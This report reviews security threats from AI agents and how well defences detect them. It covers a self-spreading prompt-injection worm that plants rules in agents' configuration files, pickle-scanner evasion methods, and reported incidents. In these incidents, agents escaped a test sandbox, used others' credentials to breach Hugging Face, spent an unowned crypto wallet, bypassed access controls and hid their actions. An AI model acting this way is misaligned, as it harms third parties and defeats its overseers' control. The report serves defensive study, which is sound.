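1. An infected agent posts what looks like routine setup advice in a shared channel.
2. Another agent follows the advice and adds the attacker's text to its own AGENTS.md file.
3. When that agent next starts, OpenClaw loads the file into the system prompt. The model treats the text as its owner's rules and carries out the payload.
4. One of the new rules makes the agent pass the advice on to other agents that it meets.

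This is prompt injection, so the attacker does not need a password or a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

Zhang and colleagues tested unmodified OpenClaw, with its default settings, on an isolated network. The infected agent tried to spread the worm by directing its target to a web page, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the worm's text directly. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of these three methods, three payloads and five models, for a total of 2,250. A trial succeeded only if the text reached the target's configuration file, the payload ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent passed the worm on.

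| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Without Nemotron, the average for the other four models is 64.5%.

Skills were the most effective route overall, but the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% may not fully reflect whether an agent would choose to install a stranger's skill. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns, and the success rate against DeepSeek rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after all three. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since success rates varied enormously between models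 in Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests, the average here is weak evidence about agents that run other models.

Some agents spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi wrote the malicious text into its configuration in 65% of trials and passed the worm on in 55%, but the payload ran in only 48%, partly because the model refused suspicious commands after the restart. An owner who looked only for damage would miss some of these infected agents. In each of 90 further trials, the text was still in the configuration file after five restarts.

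The researchers then let the worm travel through chains of up to five agents. It covered 4.8 steps on average through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages. With direct messages, each model had to reproduce the text, and the wording gradually weakened, for instance from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion.

To estimate how far an outbreak could go, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a quantity from epidemiology, the average number of new infections that each infected agent causes:

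*R* = *k* × *p*

Here *k* is the number of other agents an agent meets in each round, and *p* is the attack success rate. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1. They assumed that each agent meets five others, which gives *R* = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi. With five contacts, any success rate above 20% would make an outbreak grow. In their model, even if owners cleaned half of all infected agents in every round, 37% to 58% would remain infected.

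These projections depend heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured. The researchers applied the model to 40,000 active OpenClaw installations, as though any of them could contact any other. Many owners may never connect their agents to strangers, and the models they use vary. But a mix of agents can also help the attacker. Suppose each infected office assistant infects 0.5 other office assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 office assistants. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but every infected agent causes 1.1 new infections in total. Matsuoka's less symmetrical example gives 1.092. Those inputs are also invented, so the calculation shows only that testing each group separately could miss the danger.

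There is no sign of such a worm outside the laboratory. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that combined a dormant instruction, a trigger, spread across many agents and large-scale destruction, although most of these elements had appeared separately.

An attack can also pass between agents without copying itself. In October 2026, the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin described "protocol pivoting", in which a malicious instruction enters through one protocol and continues through another. Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that the first agent reads the instruction in outside material and turns it into a request to a second agent. Because the request appears to be a normal task from a trusted agent, the second agent may check it less strictly than a message from outside. If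 the second agent can use an MCP server that holds credentials, the attacker gains access to systems that the first agent could not reach.

Mohiuddin also found a conventional flaw at the end of such chains. An attacker could make Google's MCP Toolbox server contact internal addresses. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city fixed the same type of flaw in their own servers. These repairs confirm that the flaw was real and fairly common, but not that anyone has used a complete chain against a victim.

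### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious known case of self-directed agents began as a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

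The sandbox's one important connection to the outside was an internal server, running a product called Artifactory, that agents could use to obtain software packages. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to complete the task, and tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory. Four days later, a different agent left a note on Artifactory asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

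From 8 July, agents in the cybersecurity tests used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a first foothold to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

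They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to ExploitGym. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server.

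OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, another alert led responders to the same evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them there was no need to stop it. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It repaired what it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

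There is little doubt that the agents exceeded their authorisation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly a forbidden way to solve the task. It is less clear whether the agents deceived anyone. In July, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming, meaning a model pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. OpenAI disclosed in an August report that some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because an agent can hide how it completed a task without having any other goal.

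One likely cause is that training had rewarded similar conduct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that if an automated grader misses cheating, it gives the agent full marks and makes cheating more likely next time. This would also explain why the agents put so much effort into a test score.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents that companies use every day, because the models lacked the safeguards and system prompts of OpenAI's commercial products and their task was to break into computers. But OpenAI's other cases confirm that agents can also use borrowed credentials outside hacking tests when they are blocked from completing a task.

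### OpenAI's other published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published reports of 19 rogue AI incidents, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four disclosed most recently all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

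In one of these, an internal model working on a research task requested data from a government statistics website, which refused the request. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its chain of thought included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct, which may have rewarded the intrusion.

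In another case, a model of the GPT-5.6 Sol family had to make a payment during a test. On 26 June, it paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. The model had found the wallet's access details in public and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. In a third case, a model that was looking up public data went on to access and change an organisation's internal systems. OpenAI rated both this case and the hospital data case critical.

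The six cases OpenAI published in September involved unreleased models. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online. Fortune noted in July that models have also tried to disable oversight mechanisms in Apollo Research's tests.

Outsiders sometimes notice rogue agents before the operator does. OpenAI's agents began writing on a German wiki on 24 May and used it as another message board. A moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents created backups. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's office network first appeared on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day, about four weeks after it began. OpenAI classified the episode as research rather than a security incident.

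In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's catalogue includes an Anthropic model that escaped from a restricted environment onto the internet and an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR.

### Why the cases do not yield a rate

Calculating how often agents go rogue requires the number of tasks they attempted as well as the number of incidents, and no developer has published the number of tasks for these cases. Nineteen incidents would be alarming if a payment agent had attempted 100,000 tasks, but over ten billion tasks that might be fewer than a company would expect from its human staff.

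The number of reported incidents is also unreliable. Developers choose what to disclose, and the US transparency laws passed by September would not have covered these events, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune. Discovery also depends on how hard a developer looks, so a company with poor monitoring might report no incidents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, so it could report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

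There is also no agreed unit to count. The Hugging Face breach involved many agents over several days, but it could count as one incident. OpenAI's 19 published cases are a different set from the 19 events in the UK evaluation. METR's 44 incidents come from several developers and include only cases where the agent clearly acted against the user's intention, which leaves out many ambiguous ones.

Most of the detailed cases also come from training and testing, where developers set unusually difficult tasks and sometimes remove safeguards. A company's invoice agent has easier work and probably stricter limits, but it can spend real money. So the company could not use even a precise rate from OpenAI's laboratory to predict how often its own agent will exceed its instructions.

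## The argument that signature and perimeter controls miss these threats

The trade press often argues that a company's existing security products would not notice its AI agents misbehaving. According to an article in Techzine, which contains no measurements, these products generally work well against traditional threats but are "woefully unprepared" for AI ones, because their makers designed them to look for malicious code and suspicious traffic, not manipulative sentences.

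Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A signature-based control needs a recognisable pattern that recurs from one attack to the next.
2. Model weights, instructions in ordinary prose and the conduct of agents offer no stable pattern.
3. A perimeter control judges a request by its origin, its destination and its credentials.
4. Poisoned models, malicious tools and rogue agents act from inside, through approved channels and with valid credentials.
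5. Behavioural analytics need a stable baseline, which agents lack.

Therefore, these controls miss the threats.

The conclusion about signature and perimeter controls uses only premises 1 to 4. Premise 5 extends it to behavioural analytics. Even if all five were true, the argument would still need the assumption that a control which misses the start of an attack also misses everything the attack does afterwards.

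### Signatures for model files

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but a "pattern" can be broad or narrow. A hash matches one exact file. A rule in YARA, a language for describing malware, can match any file containing a certain combination of strings. Broad rules catch more variants of an attack but also more harmless files, so a useful signature has to be common among attacks and rare elsewhere.

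Antivirus software was built to find malicious programs, so model files that run code should be the easiest AI threat for it to catch. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) compared how scanners handled four pickle models, each of which hides its code differently. The scanners included ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and VirusTotal, which submits a file to dozens of antivirus engines. Hugging Face applies both to uploaded models.

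| Test model | How it hides the code | ClamAV | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked pickle | Puts it in a second pickle behind a harmless one | Not flagged | Flagged by 1 of 77 engines |
| Library import | Relies on another library to load the pickle | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| PickleCloak | Runs it through an obscure function in NumPy, a mathematics library | Not flagged | Not flagged |
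| Overwritten module | Runs it through a tampered copy of a standard Python component | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The overwritten module is one of three attacks that Pradhan and colleagues invented. Both services also missed their examples of the other two.

These results probably overstate the weakness of antivirus software. The library-import model runs an undisguised command, "touch HACKED", which only creates an empty file. Two of the other models list the contents of a folder or print the machine's user accounts. An antivirus company could reasonably reply that it looks for known malware and that these are harmless demonstrations. The comparison does not show whether antivirus software would detect a pickle containing a well-known password stealer. Four models chosen because they are hard to detect also cannot provide a general detection rate.

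For backdoored weights, premise 2 is more convincing. A backdoor is spread across weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, and if two attackers trained the same backdoor into different models, the files would share no distinctive bytes. A hash can still identify an exact copy of a known bad model, like the one KIberblick found on Ollama, but an attacker can change the hash by altering a single weight.

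### Signatures for instructions

There is much more evidence about skills, which mix code with prose. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested VirusTotal and 11 other detector configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only 21.6% of the malicious skills and only four of the harmless ones.

VirusTotal did much better on the 703 malicious skills the researchers had collected from public sources, flagging 87.9%, or about 618. It must therefore have flagged only about 233 (7%) of the other 3,241. Nearly all of those 3,241 came from the researchers' own system, which used AI to write malicious skills and then ran them in a sandbox to check that they worked.

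Of the 703 real skills, 609 were mainly meant to get ordinary malware onto the victim's computer, usually by describing it as something the user had to install first. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these. It missed most of the few real skills that did harm in other ways, catching 3 of 18 that sent out data, 3 of 33 that stole credentials and 1 of 15 that gained extra permissions.

Part of the gap between 88% and 7% also comes from familiarity. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, so an engine that recognised one campaign could catch hundreds of them. The generated skills were new to every antivirus company. Newly written conventional malware would be a fairer comparison, but Guo and colleagues tested only skills, so their 7% reflects both the difficulty of recognising malicious prose and the difficulty of recognising anything new.

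Defenders can write signatures for prose. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that a set of YARA rules caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of 60 harmless ones, or about 82%. Legitimate skills also tell agents to install programs, run commands and use access keys, so they contain the same words as attacks.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) attributes 482 missed skills to attackers describing malicious behaviour in ordinary language instead of writing it as commands. A stricter rule that blocked every skill that triggered a particular type of warning would have caught only 48.3% of the malicious skills and removed 29.3% of the harmless ones.

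Premise 2 is therefore too strong for prose. Malicious instructions have patterns, but harmless instructions share many of them. For example, whether "install this helper first" is an attack depends on what the helper does.

### Signatures for conduct

An agent's actions also leave records that a program can check against rules. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent working in a sealed container. Some sessions included an attack, such as a tampered MCP server or a file with hidden instructions. The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, logged every relevant system call, a program's request that the operating system open a file, start another program or make a connection.

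They then applied the default rules of Falco, a free program that watches Linux machines for suspicious system calls. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Falco's was 0.565 in one version of the test and 0.572 in the other, so its default rules were little better than guessing.

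But a small language model that King and colleagues trained on the same kind of system-call records reached an AUROC of 0.922, even on families of attack that were absent from its training, so the agents' behavior did contain a usable pattern. Falco's default rules did not describe it, probably because they were written for ordinary servers. A company could write better rules, but even with an AUROC of 0.922 it would have to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

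The type of attack determined where the evidence appeared. When a malicious tool quietly copied credentials into a log, detectors averaged 0.976 using system calls and only 0.586 using the agent's transcript and tool descriptions. When instructions were planted in documents that the agent retrieved, detectors did better with the transcript (0.906) than with system calls (0.703), because the attack changed what the agent wrote but had no distinctive effect on the operating system. A conventional endpoint product has no access to the transcript, so it would be at a disadvantage against such attacks.

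### Approved channels and valid credentials

Premise 3 fairly describes firewalls and access management, although some outbound filters also inspect content. Premise 4 fits many of the known cases. The malicious postmark-mcp package copied emails to its developer through the email service its users had chosen. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent leaked WhatsApp messages through the user's legitimate WhatsApp server. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an approved package server and then used other people's working credentials.

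Other attacks, such as reverse shells and remote-control programs like Mir2k's, leave the approved channels almost immediately because they need a connection to the attacker. Premise 4 is often true of how an attack gets in, but less often of how stolen data gets out.

A company has limited means of judging a remote MCP server before connecting to it. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 server addresses from two public directories. Only 76 responded, and 63 of those (82.9%) required a login to view their tool descriptions, so an automated scanner without an account could not check them for poisoning. The scanner could check seven servers and found nothing harmful in any of them.

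The 82.9% figure describes what an outsider can inspect before connecting, not how much a firewall can learn from traffic once the agent is using the server. A company that creates an account can also read the descriptions itself. The figure depends heavily on the sample, which came mostly from the commercial directory Smithery, where 53 of 56 responding servers required a login, compared with 10 of 20 in the official MCP directory. The measurements date from June 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

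Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 servers were on the network of a single company, Cloudflare. Sohail treats this mainly as a risk of simultaneous failure, but it also means a firewall rule based on network addresses can barely distinguish a trustworthy tool from a malicious one. A filter that reads server names could do better. But Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a newer encryption standard hides the name as well, which may make such filtering harder.

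Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, tested network products directly. They took 139 real MCP servers and added code for 29 kinds of attack, including data theft and scans of the internal network. The tools' descriptions and answers stayed the same, so the agent had no reason to suspect an attack. The researchers then captured the traffic and ran several detectors on it.

One was Suricata, a widely used free program that compares network traffic with signatures. It raised no false alarms and had a balanced accuracy of 0.516. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious tools that a detector flags and the share of harmless tools that it leaves alone. Since Suricata left every harmless tool alone, the share *d* that it detected follows from

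(*d* + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.516, so *d* = 0.032.

Suricata therefore caught about 3% of the malicious tools. Safe-NID, a detector based on machine learning, flagged every tool, including all the harmless ones.

The researchers' own detector, ShieldNet, caught nearly all of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. As with the system calls, the evidence was there, but the older products did not recognise it. The test favoured ShieldNet, however, because it had access to decrypted traffic and had trained on most of the same attacks. The malicious code also ran every time the agent called the tool, whereas a patient attacker would run it less often.

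The test also put Suricata at one disadvantage. Signature sets often include lists of addresses that criminals have used before, but those lists could not help here because the malicious code contacted randomly chosen addresses inside the test network, which harmless tools sometimes contacted too. Two members of the team are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells security for AI agents.

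Neither Falco nor Suricata is a full substitute for a commercial endpoint product with rules adjusted to the customer, and neither King and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested such a product. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), who built a monitoring system for agents at Uber, argue in *ADR* that endpoint products record file writes and network calls but not the prompt or the agent's reasoning. That follows from how the products work, but the team did not measure how many attacks the products miss as a result.

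### Baselines for agents

Human intruders also use valid credentials, and the usual response is behavioural analytics. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes it as the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. If so, premise 5 is crucial, because a company with no usable baseline for its agents can't rely on the conventional control best suited to the problem in premise 4.

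Canale and Soulis give an argument for why behaviour alone can be insufficient. They separate what an observer can record about a program into its behaviour, β, and its identity, ι. Behaviour covers such things as which kinds of program it starts and how often it makes connections. Identity covers the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

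β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

For example, an agent that contacts a language model and runs commands can behave like an ordinary script that contacts a software library and runs the same commands. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. One looked for a program such as Python that had an outgoing web connection and had started a command shell, which is common in normal software development. Their own detector also checked whether the program was contacting a known AI service, and flagged none of the twins. The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledge that a detector with more detail about timing and data volume might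 separate real agents from real scripts.

They were looking for agents that employees had installed without permission. Hijacking is harder to detect because the agent's identity does not change. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to email the quarterly accounts to an auditor. On another day, the agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice and emails them to a thief. The program, account, model and email service are the same on both days. The recipient differs, but the company may often send accounts to new people. The clearest difference is that the accountant asked for only the first email, and an endpoint product does not record that.

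Attacks can also closely resemble normal work. In King and colleagues' data, the median malicious session matched the median harmless one on the most informative system-call measurements, and the detectors separated the two groups by their more extreme sessions.

A baseline can also stop working when the company changes its agent, though it doesn't always. King and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on sessions with Claude Code, then applied them to a different model in different agent software. Three still had an AUROC of at least 0.84, but the fourth scored only 0.66 because it relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the replacement often did not. Agents change frequently, so such failures are a real maintenance problem.

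Even a good baseline produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, at realistic failure rates, most flags for agents failing at their tasks are also false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring human employees, so this is a weakness of anomaly detection in general.

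Security specialists disagree about how much to expect from anomaly detection. Some experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, considered it the most practical method for unfamiliar threats. But the study also reports the view that its record in cybersecurity is mixed and that signatures written by people have historically worked better. One interviewee warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could imitate normal activity.

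Premise 5 is most plausible for a general assistant that writes code in the morning and plans a conference in the afternoon, and much less plausible for an agent with a narrow job. An invoice agent that uses the same four tools every day may be more predictable than a human clerk, and a sudden search for a manager's password would stand out.

### Attacks that end in ordinary malware or theft

Existing controls can still catch an attack after the initial deception. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" whose instructions told users to download and run another program. No antivirus engine flagged the skill itself, but on a Mac the instructions led to a variant of Atomic Stealer, which 16 engines flagged. A user with one of those products might have avoided any loss.

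VirusTotal published the case to promote an AI feature that analyses skills, and emphasises that traditional detection failed. Traditional detection did miss the skill file, but the 16 detections suggest that it would often still have protected the user. The same may be true of Mir2k's models, because their hidden Windows program had to be extracted from the model file before it could run.

Security controls can also miss the later chance to detect an attack. ClawHub, the skill marketplace, began using VirusTotal after the February 2026 campaigns. Between February and May, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team still found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. Two delivered password stealers for Macs, which contacted the attackers' servers. Another used a file too large for the scanners' limits, an evasion method unrelated to AI.

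Outbound filtering can stop a theft whether it was caused by a backdoor, a poisoned tool description or the agent's own plan. If a company allows an agent's machine to contact only six services, an upload to any other address will fail. Such a filter would stop SilentCall's upload unless the attacker's storage was with an approved provider. It would not have stopped the ARTEX agent's malware on a machine with normal access to Hugging Face, where the malware stored the stolen data.

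Filters can also look for the stolen data itself. The Uber team used simple pattern matching to find passwords and access keys in prompts before the prompts left employees' computers. It flagged 212 distinct items, of which 206 were real credentials (97.2% precision). The team did not report how many credentials the filter missed, and an attacker could encode a password to avoid matching the pattern. Even so, this is essentially a signature-based control, and it works because access keys have recognisable forms, even if the instructions that expose them do not.

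Some attacks never reach a stage where these controls would help. When the payment agent approves a 40,000-euro invoice by itself, there is no malware to detect, and the money leaves through the company's bank. A chat template that makes a model give wrong answers sends nothing out of the network.

### A difference of degree

No product can detect all conventional malware either. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that a perfect virus detector is impossible. Suppose that a program *D* could correctly classify any other program. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* itself, spreads if *D* classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if *D* classifies it as a virus. *D* would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

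Antivirus software has remained useful despite Cohen's proof because customers need protection from the malware actually in circulation. Existing products should likewise be judged against AI threats by how many of the attacks in circulation they stop. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' collection, which is the best available estimate for that type of threat. That rate is respectable, but it could fall quickly if criminals switched to the kinds of attack in the generated set.

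The two problems still differ in practice. An analyst can usually take a suspicious program apart, work out what it does, and write a signature for its relatives. The harmful behaviour in a backdoored model may be impossible for the analyst to find in the weights. A malicious instruction is easy to find, but the analyst may not be able to describe it in a way that excludes honest instructions.

Staff at Tencent, VirusTotal and Virtue AI have made this claim, and all three have security products to promote, which is a reason for caution about how often it appears. A company that tests its own detector also chooses the attacks, and will naturally choose ones that older products miss. This does not make the measurements wrong. Guo and colleagues, who are mainly university researchers, also found that VirusTotal missed most of their generated skills, but they published the 99.3% result for real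 malware delivery alongside that finding.

### What each control would register

The table applies the five conventional controls to six threats. No study discussed here tested conventional products against backdoored weights or a rug pull, so those two rows are inferred from how the controls work. Many of the other cells are also partly inferred.

| Threat | Antivirus | Dependency scanner | Firewall and outbound filter | Access management | Behavioural analytics |
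|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file | A match if the code is known malware; often nothing if it is new | Nothing, unless the loading library has a published flaw | A download from an approved hub, then perhaps a connection to an unfamiliar address | Nothing during loading; later, logins with stolen but valid credentials | A model-loading program that starts a shell or a cryptocurrency miner |
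| Backdoored weights | A file of numbers that matches no signature | A model with no entry in the vulnerability database | Nothing before the trigger; then perhaps an upload | The agent's valid credentials | One extra command among many normal ones |
| Poisoned tool description | Ordinary text | A package with no published flaw, until someone reports it | A connection to an approved tool server | The agent's valid credentials | A file access or message that may look like part of the task |
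| Rug pull | No new file if the server is remote | A new version of a local package; no change for a remote server | The same approved server as before | The same valid access token | A change in the agent's habits, if it has a baseline |
| Hijacked agent | An email or web page without malicious code | Nothing to look up | Requests to approved services, and perhaps one to an unfamiliar address | Valid credentials and permitted actions | Perhaps an unusual recipient, sequence or amount of data |
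| Self-directed agent | Nothing, unless the agent downloads a known hacking tool | Nothing to look up | Attempts to reach blocked addresses | Refused requests, or a login that belongs to somebody else | Repeated failures, searches for passwords, use of a new account |

The dependency scanner column is the emptiest. The firewall and behavioural analytics columns contain the most potential evidence. However, much of that evidence appears only after the attack has begun to take effect, and someone still has to recognise it among normal activity.

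The evidence supports a narrower version of this argument. Signature and perimeter controls, as companies usually configure them, are poor at recognising a backdoor in a model, a malicious instruction in prose, or an agent's misuse of its own permissions. They can still stop the resulting harm when it involves known malware, a forbidden destination or a refused login. They protect least when the agent has permission to carry out the harmful act and does so through a service the company has approved.

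## Scanning and provenance checks for models and tools

General-purpose security products detect few of these threats before they cause harm, so security companies and researchers have built scanners for models, tools and skills. A company can run these scanners before it loads a model or connects a tool. It can also check a component's provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who made it, what it was made from and whether it has changed since.

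### How model scanners work

Most model scanners look for malicious pickle files, because loading one can call Python functions. A static scanner reads the file without running it, identifies the functions the file would import, and compares them with lists that the scanner's developers maintain.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, explain why scanners work poorly with either a list of forbidden functions or a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list is hard to complete because, although Python has only a few built-in functions that run arbitrary code, many functions in popular libraries call them internally. An attacker needs only one that the list leaves out. A permitted list makes the scanner flag many harmless models, because model libraries need different functions and keep adding new ones. Hugging Face's version of the PickleScan scanner uses both kinds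 of list. If a function is on neither, the user has to decide whether it is safe, and most users do not know enough to do so.

A dynamic scanner loads the model in a sandbox and records its system calls. Loading a block of numbers should not start another program, so a system call that does so is suspicious, whatever function made it. Pradhan and colleagues report that one dynamic scanner, ModelTracer, found 14 malicious models among 12,793. Dynamic scanning needs more computing power than reading a file, and it observes only what happens during that run. Malicious code can also look for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if it finds them.

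### How often attackers can evade model scanners

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published PickleCloak, a system that searches for gaps in scanners. They looked for loading paths, the ways a framework can end up reading a pickle file. A framework may unpack an archive or decompress a file before it reaches the pickle inside, and a scanner that does not follow the same steps never examines that pickle. They found 22 such paths in five frameworks, including PyTorch and NumPy, and all four scanners they tested missed 19 of them. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on every scanner. A hub can reduce the danger from these errors by treating an unfinished scan as a failure.

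PickleCloak also found 133 library functions that an attacker could use to run code. Almost all of them escaped detection, and even the best scanner missed 89%. The researchers were looking for functions that scanners overlook, whereas many criminals use the obvious ones, so the 89% figure does not measure the share of malicious models in circulation that scanners miss.

Pradhan and colleagues' ShadowPickle, from July 2026, tested ten scanners. The strongest variant of its attack, which tampers with a standard Python component, evaded detection in 63% of tests. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default and allows only a short list of functions. The researchers believe no earlier attack had done this. The loader checks whether a function's name is on the list, but the attack changes what a permitted name refers to. The researchers' suggested repairs raised the loader's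 F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 19%.

Vendors have fixed some known gaps. After researchers disclosed the stacked-pickle attack, developers changed their scanners to look past the first pickle and added the decompression library used in the attack to their forbidden lists. NVIDIA, Keras, PickleScan and the scanner company Protect AI acknowledged Liu and colleagues, and Protect AI also paid a $6,000 reward.

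There is less evidence about what vendors did in response to PickleCloak. Pradhan and colleagues ran one published PickleCloak model through eight scanners, and six flagged it. The scanners did better than in 2025, but this was a single model that vendors had had months to study. PyTorch's loader would have rejected the model without any update, because the function the model used was never on the loader's permitted list. Pradhan and colleagues also argue that adding entries to a blocklist doesn't fix the underlying problem, since more than a hundred modules in Python's public package index can run code.

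### Formats and loaders that remove the danger

A company can avoid much of this contest by accepting only safetensors files. Liu and colleagues note that pickle is still the dominant format, partly because so much existing software depends on it. A company that needs a model available only as a pickle can load it once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors, and distribute only the new file.

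PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues (2025), analyses the source code of the library that a model was made for and works out which functions a legitimate model would need. It blocks everything else during loading. The list of permitted functions can therefore be much shorter than one that has to suit every library. In the researchers' tests, PickleBall loaded about 80% of harmless models and rejected all the malicious ones.

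Failing to load a fifth of harmless models is a major drawback, but users can see the failure and look for another copy, whereas they get no warning when a scanner misses a malicious model. PickleBall still depends on the functions it permits being safe, so an attack that replaces one of them, as ShadowPickle does, might work against it too.

None of these measures protects against a malicious chat template, Python files that the user has allowed to run, or a backdoor like SilentCall's.

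### The number of false alarms

Even a scanner that attackers could not evade would struggle to find malicious models on a large hub, because they are so rare. The Malspark scan found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose that another scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms would be

(3,273,389 − 5) × 0.001 ≈ 3,273,

and the share of alerts that are real would be

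5 ÷ (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.0015, or about one in 656.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00015%.

The result depends heavily on how common malicious models are. Zhao and colleagues found about 129 per million in 2024. At that rate, the same scanner would raise about 129 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones per million models, so about one alert in nine would be real.

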